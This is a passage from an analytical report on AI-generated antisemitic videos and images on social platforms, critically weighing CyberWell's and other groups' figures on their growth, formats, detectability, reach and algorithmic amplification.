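AI-generated video increased at the same time. EDMO's *Crisis Between Israel and Iran* (2025), a summary of the false stories fact-checkers recorded that month, lists AI videos of a destroyed Ben Gurion airport and of devastation in Tel Aviv and Haifa. Most of the false stories exaggerated the effect of Iran's attacks. The summary independently supports CyberWell's timing, although it covers disinformation about a war, not antisemitism.

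However, the war can't explain most of the dataset, because only about a fifth of the posts concern violent events of any kind, and some of those are about later attacks, such as the shooting at Bondi Beach in December. Surges caused by events also tend to fade. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, CyberWell tracked the phrase "Hitler was right" on X, and Ynetnews' *Report warns of surge in AI-generated Holocaust denial ahead of Yom HaShoah* published the results. On the worst day the phrase appeared in 3,843 posts, nearly six times the earlier average of 669, but the average since the start of the war was 847, an increase of only 26%. This was the only increase the article quantified, and although its headline refers to AI-generated content, people can type the phrase without AI.

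New tools explain the later posts better. Google released Veo 3 in May 2025, and OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September. Both could generate speech along with the picture, so users could make a short comic scene from a single prompt. The "promised 3,000 years ago" joke fits this explanation closely. CyberWell found it as a typed comment in January 2025, and by early July users were turning it into videos with Veo 3. But the man who made the Tel Aviv song had already used Suno in March, for a song blaming Jews for the assassination of John F. Kennedy. He had the tool before June, so the war is the likelier reason his second song spread so widely.

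If the tools were the main cause, AI-generated antisemitism may have grown only as fast as AI-generated video in general. CyberWell doesn't estimate how much short video was AI-generated in any month, so the two growth rates can't be compared. More AI-generated antisemitism also doesn't necessarily mean more antisemitism overall, because someone who would once have posted a drawn caricature may now post an animated one. There is a hint of this substitution in CyberWell's annual report, where Holocaust denial and distortion fell from 11% of its confirmed posts in 2024 to less than 8% in 2025. CyberWell suggests that stricter enforcement pushed some users towards coded mockery and AI-generated content that treats the Holocaust as a joke.

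### Evidence from other counts

AI-generated antisemitism was on a mainstream platform well before CyberWell's turning point. Gaba and De Cristofaro collected their images between April and July 2024 and judged 66 of them to be AI-generated. Of those, 19 (28.8%) were antisemitic, including a parody of a Pixar poster that mocked Jewish families in much the same style as the film trailers in CyberWell's report. Although the paper is about 4chan, more than 800 of the original 900 images came from an X account that specialised in reposting AI images and memes from the forum. The researchers chose the account for that reason, so their percentages can't serve as a baseline for X. But the findings do make it harder to believe that only five such posts existed across five platforms in early 2025.

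Other organisations have better methods for tracking change, though none of their figures isolates AI-generated antisemitism. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, publishes monthly briefings on antisemitic posts. *How the briefings are made* describes a standing procedure, notes any changes to it from month to month, and states where ISD analyses only a 20% sample. That is the right design for a time series, but ISD does not name TikTok, the largest source of posts in CyberWell's AI dataset, among its platforms.

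Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tracked the false story that Iranian strikes had destroyed Tel Aviv during the 2026 war and found more than 50,000 posts about it on X in under three weeks. AI-generated images helped the story spread, which suggests that the pattern of June 2025 returned with the next war. However, the count covers a false claim about a war, and many of the people who repeated it may simply have believed it.

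CyberWell's figures on antisemitism in general are a much better basis for a claim about growth than a collection of confirmed examples. JNS's *Online hatred of Jews spiked 36.6% in 11 months* reports that CyberWell's software flagged 135,556 likely antisemitic posts in the eleven months before October 7, 2023 and 185,229 in the eleven months after. Nobody had checked most of those posts, and the totals are comparable only if the software and its dictionary stayed the same. Among the posts CyberWell's analysts confirmed, the share with violent content rose from 5.1% before the Hamas attack to 13.3% eleven months later, and then only to 15.7% in 2025. Most of that increase came before the new video tools, so AI can't have been its main cause.

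The number of AI-generated antisemitic posts on the major platforms probably rose in mid-2025. New tools had made them much easier to produce, a war had given people a reason to make them, and fact-checkers saw a burst of AI video then. The size of the rise is unknown. The 34-fold difference in CyberWell's monthly averages is probably larger than the real increase, because analysts had more reason to look for such posts after June than before. The evidence that antisemitism became a larger share of AI-generated content is much weaker, because nobody has measured that share.

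It is also unclear whether the number was still growing in early 2026. A November 2026 CyberWell news release about a talk in which Cohen Montemayor discussed the AI study contains no newer count. CyberWell dates the 307 posts only relative to June 2025, but it could answer part of the question from its own records. Totals for each of the fourteen months would show whether the posts peaked with the war, jumped after each new video tool came out or increased steadily.

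## What do the posts look like, and why are they hard to recognise?

Most of the 307 posts put old claims about Jews into new formats. CyberWell found three main narratives: Jews as greedy or obsessed with money (33.2% of posts), Holocaust-related hate (21.5%), and violent rhetoric after attacks and other news events (21.2%). A post can contain more than one narrative, so these three cover at most about 233 posts, and at least 74 fit none of them. CyberWell doesn't break down the remainder, but its examples include conspiracy claims about 9/11 and the video that a user had Grok make from an election photograph. The video draws on the blood libel, the old myth that Jews kill Christian children for their blood. In it, a crying child brings a jug of blood to a group of laughing Orthodox men and a candidate for mayor of New York.

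The greed narrative was most common on TikTok, where users often made the videos with Sora. It needs very few words because viewers can infer it from a character in Orthodox dress chasing coins or robbing a bank. Blue Square Alliance's *How OpenAI’s Sora Is Being Weaponized to Spread Antisemitism* describes similar videos from the Sora app's first weeks, including one of a man in a skullcap sinking into a room full of gold coins.

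Holocaust material appeared most often on Facebook and Instagram, and event-driven violence on TikTok. The violent posts vary widely in tone. One is an AI-generated scene of a gunman with a swastika on his weapon shooting Jewish men, women and children. Another, an Arabic-language video on X, is much closer to political rhetoric and presents violence against Jews as an ethical response to Israel's actions. It combines burning cities and shrouded bodies with a first-person monologue that echoes the manifesto of the man who shot two Israeli embassy employees in Washington in May 2025.

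### The formats

The best-known format is the fake trailer for an animated family film. In one that CyberWell found on YouTube, Jewish children plan an escape from a concentration camp run by a cheerful Hitler. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and Glorify Hitler* describes an Instagram trailer with the same title that had more than 290,000 likes. A TikTok version resembles a video game advertisement and includes poison gas as merchandise. The humour in all of them comes from the contrast between a familiar, gentle style and mass murder, and they rarely deny that the murder happened.

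Fabricated news segments seem credible because they look like television. One Instagram video with 162,300 likes imitates an American breakfast programme. Its presenters ask restaurant workers about a very large order, a coded way of suggesting that the Nazis could not have killed six million people. The account that posted it drew nearly a fifth of all the views in the dataset and linked to a shop selling antisemitic merchandise, so its owner may have had a financial motive as well as an ideological one. Another of the creator's videos blamed Jews and Israelis for wildfires in Patagonia and included real footage of an allegedly Israeli person starting a fire.

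Faked images of victims work only if people believe they are real. One user posted the picture of the injured man at Bondi Beach having blood painted on his face, and added a screenshot meant to show that it probably wasn't AI-generated. Nobody mistakes a trailer about a concentration camp for a real film, so users who post one don't need to offer such evidence.

In some posts, the hateful message is only in the audio. TikTok lets users take the sound from one video and attach it to their own. According to CyberWell, users had attached the clip blaming Israel for 9/11 to nearly 60,000 videos, often over footage from games such as Roblox and Clash Royale. With the sound off, many of these would look like ordinary gaming videos.

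### How the "promised 3,000 years ago" joke changed

CyberWell traces the joke through three stages, with one post for each. The first is a Facebook comment from January 2025. Someone had mocked Israel with a picture of its flag on rolls of toilet paper, and a commenter replied that Jews would claim even the toilet paper was promised to them 3,000 years ago.

In early July, a TikTok user turned the line into a video with Veo 3. In the video, a Jewish man in a market claims a stranger's watch, and over the next minute similar characters claim a chair, a wallet, the Moon and New York City. The format is easy to extend because it works with any object. The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI-generated memes show Orthodox Jews in absurd settings* mentions sandwiches and garden chairs.

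Some versions also referred to the Holocaust. CyberWell's August 2025 news release, *"Promised 3,000 Years Ago" Antisemitic AI-Generated Meme Takes Flight Online*, describes a video in which the character says he was promised six million followers. An Instagram user with 1.5 million followers had posted it, and CyberWell found more than 100 videos with the same audio.

The third stage followed the shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in December 2025. A user on X applied the phrase to Eli Schlanger, a rabbi killed in the attack, to mock him and justify his death. By then, enough people knew the joke's format that a few words under a news story could bring it to mind without a video.

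People were making the joke before they had Veo 3, and the cruellest use of the joke required only typing. The AI video tool gave the joke a standard character and setting that millions of people could recognise. How far this increased the joke's spread is unknown, because the three posts show that each use existed but not how common it was.

CyberWell's *Antisemitism as Gym Humor* (2026), an article published two weeks after the AI report, describes a later version of the joke. Real people hang a rope attachment from a weights machine over their heads to imitate sidelocks, then claim the equipment was promised to them. CyberWell says the trend is rooted in generative AI and that people used it to script and plan the videos. It offers no evidence for this, and people could easily plan such a simple joke without AI. The same article describes footage of a man harassing a Jewish woman on a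 New York street. When a bystander suggested that they shake hands, he answered with a version of the line. The footage is good evidence that the phrase has moved into everyday abuse, though he could have picked it up from a comment, an AI video or a friend.

### The song about Tel Aviv

The song spread differently, because people mostly copied a single work. Its creator, who had already posted Holocaust denial, released it on X on June 19, 2025, the seventh day of the war between Israel and Iran. By June 25, posts containing the song had drawn 2.4 million likes, replies and shares on X alone, according to CyberWell. It had also reached Spotify and Apple Music. On YouTube, a user paired it with pictures of destruction in Israel. *Major Music Streaming Platforms Host Songs Calling to 'Globalize the Intifada'*, an undated article by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, reported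 that versions were still available on Spotify, Amazon and Apple Music and that versions on YouTube had drawn millions of views.

Listeners interpreted the song differently. Aaj English TV's *Boom Boom Tel Aviv* (2025), an article by a Pakistani broadcaster, presented it as a "powerful and satirical critique" of Israel's actions in Gaza, aimed at Israelis who had mocked the deaths of women and children there. The lyrics do make that accusation, but they also blame Jews as a group. The Combat Antisemitism Movement calls the song's creator a white nationalist, which many people who shared it to protest the war in Gaza probably didn't know. A moderator who sees only a short extract has to interpret it without knowing who made the song or how it continues.

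The song should have been easier to contain than the joke. Platforms already match recordings to enforce copyright, and the same method can find a banned song under any picture unless someone has altered the sound enough to defeat it. The joke has no original recording to match. Someone can generate a new version with a new character claiming a new object, and the file will share only the idea with the last one. AI tools let people make such variations with almost no effort, which is a bigger problem for moderators than copying.

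### Why each part looks harmless

One TikTok video in the report shows a squirrel in a black hat and sidelocks stealing a bag of money from a bank, to the tune of "Hava Nagila", a Jewish folk song. Nobody in the video says anything about Jews, and each element is harmless on its own. Cartoon animals often steal things, religious Jews wear black hats and sidelocks, and people play "Hava Nagila" at weddings. The stereotype appears only when a viewer combines the animal, the clothes, the theft and the music.

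Linguists call this kind of message implicit, because the audience has to complete it from what they already know. According to CyberWell, studies of implicit antisemitism by Daniela Santus and Cristina Bettin (2025) and by Matthias J. Becker, Jordan Blatter and Oksana Stanevich (2026) found that antisemitic content online, including AI-generated content, often takes the form of political comment or satire, particularly about the Holocaust and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. CyberWell also cites a 2025 study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania, who tested moderation systems based on language models and found them inconsistent at detecting implicit antisemitism. Detecting it in video is unlikely to be easier, because the message can also depend on pictures and sound.

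Filters that check text, images and audio separately will miss the squirrel post, because its caption is innocent, its image is a cartoon and its audio is a folk song. Making any one filter stricter would mostly remove harmless posts. For example, a rule against "Hava Nagila" or common Yiddish expressions would remove far more posts by Jews celebrating weddings than posts mocking them.

CyberWell's *The Weaponization of Jewish Culture* calls the music a "trojan horse" that draws viewers in and helps a post avoid detection, yet its article on gym videos says the same song makes it unmistakable that Jews are the target. Both can be true, since a person who recognises the tune knows at once that the joke is about Jews, while a program that looks for slurs won't find any.

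AI labels don't help much either. TikTok correctly marked the squirrel video as AI-generated, but viewers could already tell that the bank robbery wasn't real, and the label had no bearing on whether the video was antisemitic. Realism matters only for the minority of formats that try to deceive, such as the pictures of victims, though CyberWell and Blue Square Alliance both emphasise how realistic AI video has become.

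The removal figures fit the idea that platforms handle explicit posts better. Platforms removed 63.5% of all the posts but 87.3% of those that called for or justified violence, which means they removed only about 52% of the others. The comparison is rough because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the platforms, and because some of the other posts are explicit too. For example, the video of a man making gold coins fly through the air has a soundtrack that openly curses Jews.

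The difficulty of recognising the message only partly explains why these posts stay up. After CyberWell reported the "promised" videos in 2025, some platforms reviewed them and decided they were allowed, replying that their rules on bullying and harassment did not cover fictional characters. A current AI model that can process pictures and sound together could probably explain the squirrel joke if asked, but the platform would still have to pay to run it on a vast number of uploads and decide how insulting a joke about a religious group must be to break a rule.

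### Jokes and disclaimers

Many of the posts carry disclaimers, such as the tags "#satire" or "#darkhumor" or a statement that the video is for educational purposes. CyberWell argues that these disclaimers hide the user's intention and make removal less likely. A moderator with a few seconds to judge a clip might well give a declared joke the benefit of the doubt, especially where a platform's rules protect satire.

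CyberWell defines disclaimers too broadly. It counts "#funny" and "#meme" as attempts to disguise a post's purpose, but people also use such tags to help others find a video. The supermarket video in which an Orthodox man leaves without paying has "#funny" in its title alongside a misspelled "#antisemetic", which someone trying to avoid attention would probably leave out. The image of the gunman carries an openly anti-Jewish tag next to several meant to get the post into more people's feeds. These users seem to have cared more about reaching viewers than about avoiding detection.

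The report doesn't compare removal rates for posts with and without a disclaimer, so it can't show that the tags work. The best evidence that humour protects a post comes from the article on gym videos. CyberWell says there that platforms were slow to act on the original joke partly because of its comic framing, but later removed or labelled a significant portion of the posts CyberWell reported. It gives no figures for either period. If the account is right, the protection was temporary, and moderators learned to recognise the format once someone had explained it to them.

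AI may offer a further excuse. Combat Antisemitism Movement argues in *How AI Is Mass Producing the Oldest Antisemitic Lie* that users can blame the image or the algorithm for an offensive result. That excuse has some merit when a vague prompt produces a caricature that nobody asked for. But a person who sees the result and posts it has made a choice, and most of the examples in CyberWell's report are too specific to be accidents.

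### Fake rabbis

CyberWell's report doesn't cover AI-generated rabbis, a format that doesn't rely on humour. In May 2026, Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated “Rabbi” Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) identified 49 TikTok accounts that use such a character as their presenter. The character offers viewers the supposed financial secrets of the Jews and "admits" that Jews cheat the system and control industries. Together, the accounts had more than 950,000 followers and over 10 million likes.

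These videos are harder for moderators to judge than the squirrel because the tone is friendly, even admiring, and the speaker appears to be Jewish himself. A hostile claim about Jews that would sound like an accusation from an outsider sounds like a confession from a rabbi. The Combat Antisemitism Movement argues that viewers therefore drop their usual scepticism and can tell themselves that Jews are the ones saying it. That seems plausible, but the organisation didn't test it on viewers. Some may take the videos as real advice, and others may see an obvious fake and enjoy the joke.

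The Combat Antisemitism Movement also describes the accounts as a coordinated campaign, but its evidence for that is weak. Its researchers closely examined 24 videos from four of the 49 accounts and inferred coordination from the similar stories, wording and themes. People who copy a successful format produce the same similarities, especially if they use the same AI tools and similar prompts. Shared payment details, links to the same shop or identical posting times would be much better evidence of a single operator.

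The format has obvious commercial appeal. Israel365 News' *Meta Deletes Fake “Rabbi” AI Account After Reaching 1.4 Million* (2026) reported in April that one such character had gained more than 1.4 million Instagram followers before it went offline, more than all 49 TikTok accounts combined. An audience of that size would be enough to attract imitators who had no interest in Jews one way or the other. The Combat Antisemitism Movement had found over 70 similar accounts on Instagram, and Meta removed many of them after the group contacted it, according to JNS's *Report exposes network of fake AI ‘rabbis’ promoting antisemitism on TikTok* (2026).

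### Are the posts aimed at children?

CyberWell wrote that users package some of the posts in formats "designed to appeal to younger audiences". News coverage made this claim more strongly. Ynet reported in *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids* that much of the content was aimed at children and teenagers, and according to Swindle's headline in the Algemeiner, the videos target children.

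The evidence that the posts are aimed at young people is mainly their style. The trailers look like children's films, and the clip about 9/11 often plays over games popular with children. CyberWell also found the trailers next to posts that encouraged school shootings or made light of the sexual abuse of minors. It has no data on the age of anyone who watched, liked or shared the posts, and it does not say how many of the 307 posts use a youth-oriented format.

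An animated style is weak evidence of a young target audience. Futurism's *Slop Season* describes Disney-style trailers with extremely dark humour about the Holocaust, Jeffrey Epstein and the 9/11 hijackers as one of the most popular trends on Sora. Viewers need to know both the cheerful style and the horrific subject to get the joke, so the trailers seem to suit older teenagers and young adults better than small children. The trend may also explain some of the disturbing posts that CyberWell found nearby, since CyberWell's examples include references to Epstein and 9/11-style attacks. Ynet describes the neighbouring material as "meant to groom or sexualize minors", which goes beyond what those examples show.

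Children can still come across the videos, regardless of the intended audience. For ISD's *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), analysts set up ten TikTok profiles of British 15-year-olds with different interests, two of them neutral. They watched relevant videos manually for an hour and a half, then had a bot interact with the feed for 14 days, and collected more than 5,500 recommended videos. *Amplifying Antisemitism* describes how recommendations led from neutral lifestyle videos to political and conspiratorial ones, and reports harmful material in comments, stickers and sounds as well as in the videos. The sounds are particularly relevant because the 9/11 clip spread that way.

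The test can't show how often an ordinary teenager would see an AI-generated post, because it covered antisemitic content generally and the analysts had steered most of the profiles towards particular topics. TikTok and Meta hold the ages that users gave when they signed up, so they could estimate this much better. Some children lie about their age, but even rough figures on the ages of the trailers' viewers would be better evidence than the style of the animation.

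## How many people saw the posts, and did algorithms push them?

CyberWell counted 30,345,631 views of the 307 posts, along with 2,664,979 likes, 146,126 shares and 43,658 comments. Nobody knows how many people saw the posts. A view means a platform showed or played a post once, so someone who watches a looping video three times may add three views, and someone who comes across ten of the posts adds at least ten. A view also counts the same whether the person admired the post, was horrified by it or swiped past after half a second.

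Platforms also define a view differently. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view every time a Short (its short vertical video) starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even if that user wrote it. CyberWell's total adds these different kinds of views together. In its news release headline, CyberWell wrote "Reach to Tens of Millions", which sounds like a number of people rather than views.

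In other ways the total is too low. On Facebook and Instagram, it counts views only for videos and reels, so still images add likes but no views. For posts that platforms later removed, it can include only the views recorded before removal, and CyberWell doesn't say when it recorded view counts.

CyberWell calls the AI dataset its most viewed to date, which is hard to reconcile with its own annual report for 2025. That report put views on X alone at almost 30 million, and X supplied only 37% of that year's posts. The AI dataset could have more views only if the other four platforms added almost nothing to the 2025 total.

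The AI posts don't seem to have been unusually popular either. In its submission to the Australian royal commission, CyberWell described 300 posts that denied the October 7, 2023 attacks and drew over 25 million views within weeks, or about 83,000 each. The AI posts averaged 99,000 views, or 85,000 without one very successful account. Generative AI made such posts easier to produce, but these averages give little sign that it made each one more popular than earlier conspiracy claims.

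Still, AI-generated antisemitism has drawn far more than 30 million views overall. The audio clip blaming Israel for 9/11 had more than 50 million views across the first 50 TikTok videos that used it. The dataset's posts outside Instagram have only about 11.4 million views in total, so at least 39 million of the clip's views must come from videos that CyberWell didn't include.

### A few posts drew much of the audience

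CyberWell published percentages for several groups of posts, which are enough to work out rough averages.

| Group | Posts | Views | Views per post | Engagement per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 307 | 30.3 million | 99,000 | 9,300 |
| Instagram | 76 | 18.9 million | 249,000 | 24,400 |
| Other four platforms | 231 | 11.4 million | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| One Instagram account | 17 | 5.6 million | 332,000 | not published |
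| Violent content | 102 | 10.2 million | 100,000 | 11,600 |
| All other content | 205 | 20.1 million | 98,000 | 8,200 |

Instagram had 24.8% of the posts but 62.4% of the views and 64.9% of the engagement. The only account in the table belongs to the maker of the fake news segments, whose video about the pizza order received 6% of all the likes in the dataset.

Even without that account, the Instagram posts average about 225,000 views, more than four times the average elsewhere. Instagram may have given this material a larger audience than other platforms did. But CyberWell's analysts may also have been more likely to notice Instagram posts once they were popular, or Instagram reels may get more views than Facebook posts even when the content is harmless. CyberWell would need view counts for ordinary posts on each platform to tell these explanations apart.

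The averages are also a poor guide to a typical post. CyberWell doesn't publish a median, and a few widely viewed posts can raise an average a lot. One of the TikTok trailers it chose as examples had about 66,500 views, a third below the dataset's average.

JNS's *Instagram algorithm promoted accounts selling extremist merchandise* reports on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found an even more concentrated audience. The group, which campaigns against online abuse, identified 11 Instagram accounts with 1.5 billion views, about 50 times the total in CyberWell's dataset. The accounts sold racist and extremist goods as well as antisemitic ones, so many of those views were probably of content unrelated to Jews.

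### Did the most extreme posts reach the widest audiences?

In its news release, CyberWell described the engagement figures as "illustrating" that "the most extreme material spread the fastest and reached the widest audiences". Ynet repeated the claim with the weaker word "suggesting".

The view counts contradict the claim about audiences. Posts calling for or justifying violence made up 33.2% of the dataset and received 33.7% of the views. But they received 41.4% of the engagement, about 42% more per post than other posts. So people who saw these posts were more likely to react to them, usually with a like, since likes make up 93% of all engagement.

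Some of the difference may come from how views are counted. Meta hosted more of the violent posts than any other company, and this dataset records likes but not views for Meta's still images. If many of the violent posts were images, they had more viewers and fewer reactions per viewer than the figures show.

CyberWell gives no data on speed, but there is a reasonable argument that the violent posts spread faster than the others. Platforms eventually removed most of them, so they probably had less time to collect views. If they still reached the same average, they spread faster. CyberWell could test this by publishing the dates on which each post appeared, was removed and had its views recorded.

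### Is violence really twice as common in AI-generated posts?

CyberWell also says violent content is "more than twice as likely" to appear in AI-generated antisemitic posts as in user-generated ones, which presumably means posts made without AI. Its general figure for violent content in 2025 was 15.7%. The 33.2% figure is 2.1 times that, so the claim is narrowly correct.

Excluding copies of the song about Tel Aviv could eliminate the margin. If n of the 102 violent posts are copies, the violent share of the remaining posts is (102 − n) / (307 − n). Excluding nine copies lowers the ratio to just below two, and excluding 30 lowers the violent share to 26%, or 1.7 times the general figure.

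Whether to remove the copies depends on the question. Every copy counts in a measure of how many violent posts are circulating among users. But if the question is whether AI tools lead people to make more violent material, 30 copies of one song are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. A fair comparison would then also remove copied slogans and memes from the general data.

CyberWell's general figure for 2025 probably includes the AI posts it found that year, and this overlap would have the opposite effect. If 250 of the roughly 2,300 posts its analysts confirmed were AI posts, and a third of those 250 were violent, the violent share of the other posts would be 13.6% and the ratio would rise to 2.4.

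Timing is a bigger problem than either. Nearly all the AI posts date from June 2025 or later, a period that began with a war and included the Bondi Beach shooting, while the general figure covers all of 2025. Posts of any kind tend to become more violent after such events. The AI posts CyberWell found were more often violent than the others it found, but the comparison can't show whether AI contributed to the difference.

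### Why engagement can't reveal what an algorithm did

CyberWell writes that the views and engagement "point to" increasing algorithmic amplification. Public view counts can't establish that, because they combine views from people who follow the account, search for the subject, receive the video from a friend or see it in a recommended feed. An account with 1.4 million followers, like the fake rabbi's in Jewish Insider's *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram* (2026), could get hundreds of thousands of views on a post without any recommendations.

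Likes are no better as evidence of algorithmic promotion, because a post may collect them simply by being widely seen, even if they can also lead a recommendation algorithm to show it to more people. CyberWell would also need comparable figures from at least two periods to show that amplification is *increasing*.

Follower counts would help show whether algorithms pushed the posts, but CyberWell doesn't report them for the accounts in its dataset. If an account with 200 followers gets 300,000 views on TikTok, recommendations are by far the most likely reason. The platforms have much better information because they know how each view came about, and they show some of it to account owners.

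Strictly speaking, amplification is the difference between what people see with an algorithm and what they would have seen without it. Twitter measured this directly in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022). The study compared how far politicians' tweets travelled in algorithmic feeds with how far they travelled among nearly two million randomly chosen accounts whose feeds Twitter had left in chronological order. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Only a platform can run such an experiment on its whole service, so outsiders usually create test accounts and record what the platform recommends.

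### Tests on Instagram

For a test published in November 2026, the Nexus Project used a new Instagram account that followed only Instagram's official account. Its testers entered the word "synagogue" in the search box and played several of the results. At the top was a video, made with AI, in which Jews worship the Antichrist inside a synagogue. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the entire feed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that the first video had over a million views and that more than half of the antisemitic posts in the feed came from verified accounts.

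The search result is stronger evidence of algorithmic promotion than the feed, because the account had no history when Instagram put that video at the top of the results for an ordinary religious word. By the time the feed filled up, the testers had watched one antisemitic reel after another, and any system that learns from viewing would have offered them more. The feed is still a reason for concern, because a curious teenager might do the same, but it doesn't show what Instagram recommends to people who show no interest in the subject.

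Harrison Dupré, writing for the technology site Futurism, repeated the search with a decoy account and found a similar AI-generated video among the first results. When the testers typed "Jews", Instagram suggested a search for the claim that Jews control everything. The next day, the feed contained even more hateful material. This check was informal and included no count, but it makes it much less likely that the Nexus result was an accident. The Nexus Project also criticizes the IHRA definition, so the finding doesn't depend on CyberWell's side of that dispute.

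Meta told Futurism that the Nexus report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. Both sides could be right, because Meta's measure of prevalence covers posts that break its own rules, and it loosened those rules in January 2025. People could therefore see more hostile posts without the official figure rising. A small number of accounts could also have very bad feeds even if the average across billions of views is low.

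The Antisemitism Research Center (ARC), the research arm of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, tested Instagram without searching for content about Jews. In *Escaping the Matrix*, Marks (2026) followed one account interested in wellness and another in fitness. Both engaged only with mainstream self-improvement material, according to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*. Instagram showed the wellness account coded antisemitic content in its first session. By the third day, Marks classified 31% of the content recorded from the wellness account and 18% from the fitness account as explicitly antisemitic.

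This design comes closer to testing whether people who never look for antisemitism will be shown it. Marks also found that Instagram sent both accounts some of the same posts, which is hard to explain by the testers' choices alone. But two accounts are a very small sample. The percentages describe only recorded content, so they would overstate the problem if the testers were more likely to record a post because it was offensive. Marks archived the material publicly, so other researchers can check the classifications.

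*Engineered Exposure* (2026), an earlier ARC investigation for Combat Antisemitism Movement, gave a much larger number with weaker support. It documented 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram recommended over four days in March. The posts had 5.3 million likes, and the report estimated that they had reached 150 to 280 million users. That implies 28 to 53 users per like, whereas the posts in CyberWell's dataset had about 11 views per like. At CyberWell's ratio, the 100 posts would have had about 60 million views, from fewer people.

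### Do antisemitic clips do better than other clips?

ARC also compared antisemitic videos with other videos from the same five Instagram accounts, which repost short clips from livestreams (Marks, 2026, *The Clip Economy*). The accounts posted 2,800 videos between June 14 and July 14, 2026, and ARC analysed 1,960 of them, all with more than 5,000 views (Lempkowicz, 2026, *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*). It classified 92 of these (4.7%) as antisemitic. Among each account's 15 most viewed videos, 24 of 75 (32%) were antisemitic.

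Lempkowicz's headline figure comes from dividing 32% by 4.7%, which gives 6.8. That compares the top videos with the whole sample. Comparing antisemitic videos with the others, as the article claims to do, requires calculating how often each kind reached the top 15. Of the 92 antisemitic videos, 24 did (26%), compared with 51 of the 1,868 others (2.7%). The antisemitic videos were therefore nearly ten times as likely to reach the top 15, a larger difference than the headline figure.

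The 5,000-view limit doesn't undermine this finding either. ARC left out 840 videos, and if many of them were antisemitic clips that few people watched, counting them would lower the success rate of antisemitic clips. But the difference would disappear only if at least 804 of the 840 were antisemitic.

The study compares antisemitic clips with other videos from the same accounts, so a difference in follower numbers can't explain the gap. Recommendations are an obvious possible explanation, but the antisemitic clips may also have featured more famous streamers or more heated arguments, and viewers may have sent them to friends more often. The study mostly covers real people talking on livestreams, not AI-generated material, and its five accounts were chosen for their links to controversial streamers, so they can't represent Instagram as a whole.

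### What TikTok showed to children's accounts

The most detailed of these tests is *Amplifying Antisemitism*, an ISD study of ten teenage TikTok profiles. Two neutral profiles served as controls. Of the other eight, two took an interest in the Israel-Palestine conflict without favouring a side, two were left-wing, two were right-wing, one followed male lifestyle influencers and one searched for far-right terms. In September 2025, analysts trained each profile in six short sessions, watching relevant videos to the end and scrolling past the others. A bot then took over and compared each video's description with about ten words chosen for that profile. It watched for at least a minute if there was a match and swiped on if there wasn't.

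The profile interested in male lifestyle influencers received antisemitic conspiracy theories after about an hour. In the profile's last training session, TikTok showed it four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. One left-wing profile had searched for topics such as climate protests and support for refugees. TikTok began recommending pro-Palestinian videos to it although it had not searched for anything about the Middle East, and by the sixth session some videos referred to a "Zionist occupied government". The control profiles mostly saw videos about culture and everyday life, and profiles without an interest in politics were much less likely to receive antisemitic content.

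ISD describes how quickly the feeds could change but doesn't give an overall share of antisemitic videos. It says most of the antisemitic content fell under conspiracy theories, a theme with 233 videos. That would mean fewer than 466 antisemitic videos in total, or under 7% of the 6,817 videos in the study's table of themes. This limit is only approximate, because ISD elsewhere gives the total number of videos as "over 5,500" and says antisemitic content was most prominent in videos about the conflict and national politics. A share near 7% would still be a lot for a child's account, though the control profiles better show what a child with no interest in these subjects would see.

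ISD also examined Rumble, a lightly moderated video site. Analysts collected 4,412 videos from its "Editor's Picks" section and used keywords to narrow them to 254. A language model then searched the transcripts and found possibly relevant passages in 17 videos. Judging by its name, the section may reflect an editor's choices more than an algorithm's, although the study's subtitle refers to recommender algorithms.

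Together, the tests make it likely that recommendations brought antisemitic videos to some people who hadn't searched for them, particularly on Instagram and TikTok. None of the tests tracked any of CyberWell's 307 posts or compared AI-generated videos with other antisemitic videos, so it is still unknown whether algorithms favour the AI-generated ones.

### Does online hate change attitudes or lead to violence?

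CyberWell told the Australian royal commission that violent rhetoric online and violence offline are "closely interconnected". One of its examples is the man accused of setting fire to a synagogue in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2026, who called the building a "Synagogue of Satan". CyberWell often finds that phrase on social media, but it comes from the New Testament, so he could have learned it elsewhere. CyberWell's figures also show posts surging after attacks, so a correlation alone can't establish that posts cause attacks.

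Economists have found ways around that problem. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily than in similar towns where they didn't. The researchers then looked at internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off from the posts without changing how they feel about refugees. If the posts had no effect, the pattern should have continued during outages, but it weakened or disappeared. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook helped turn existing hostility into violence, not that it created the hostility.

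The effect may depend heavily on local attitudes. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova (2019) compared Russian cities where the social network VK spread early, partly because some of its first student users came from there, with cities where it spread later. Wider use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find each other and organise. They also found, using a survey, that social media made young and less educated people more xenophobic.

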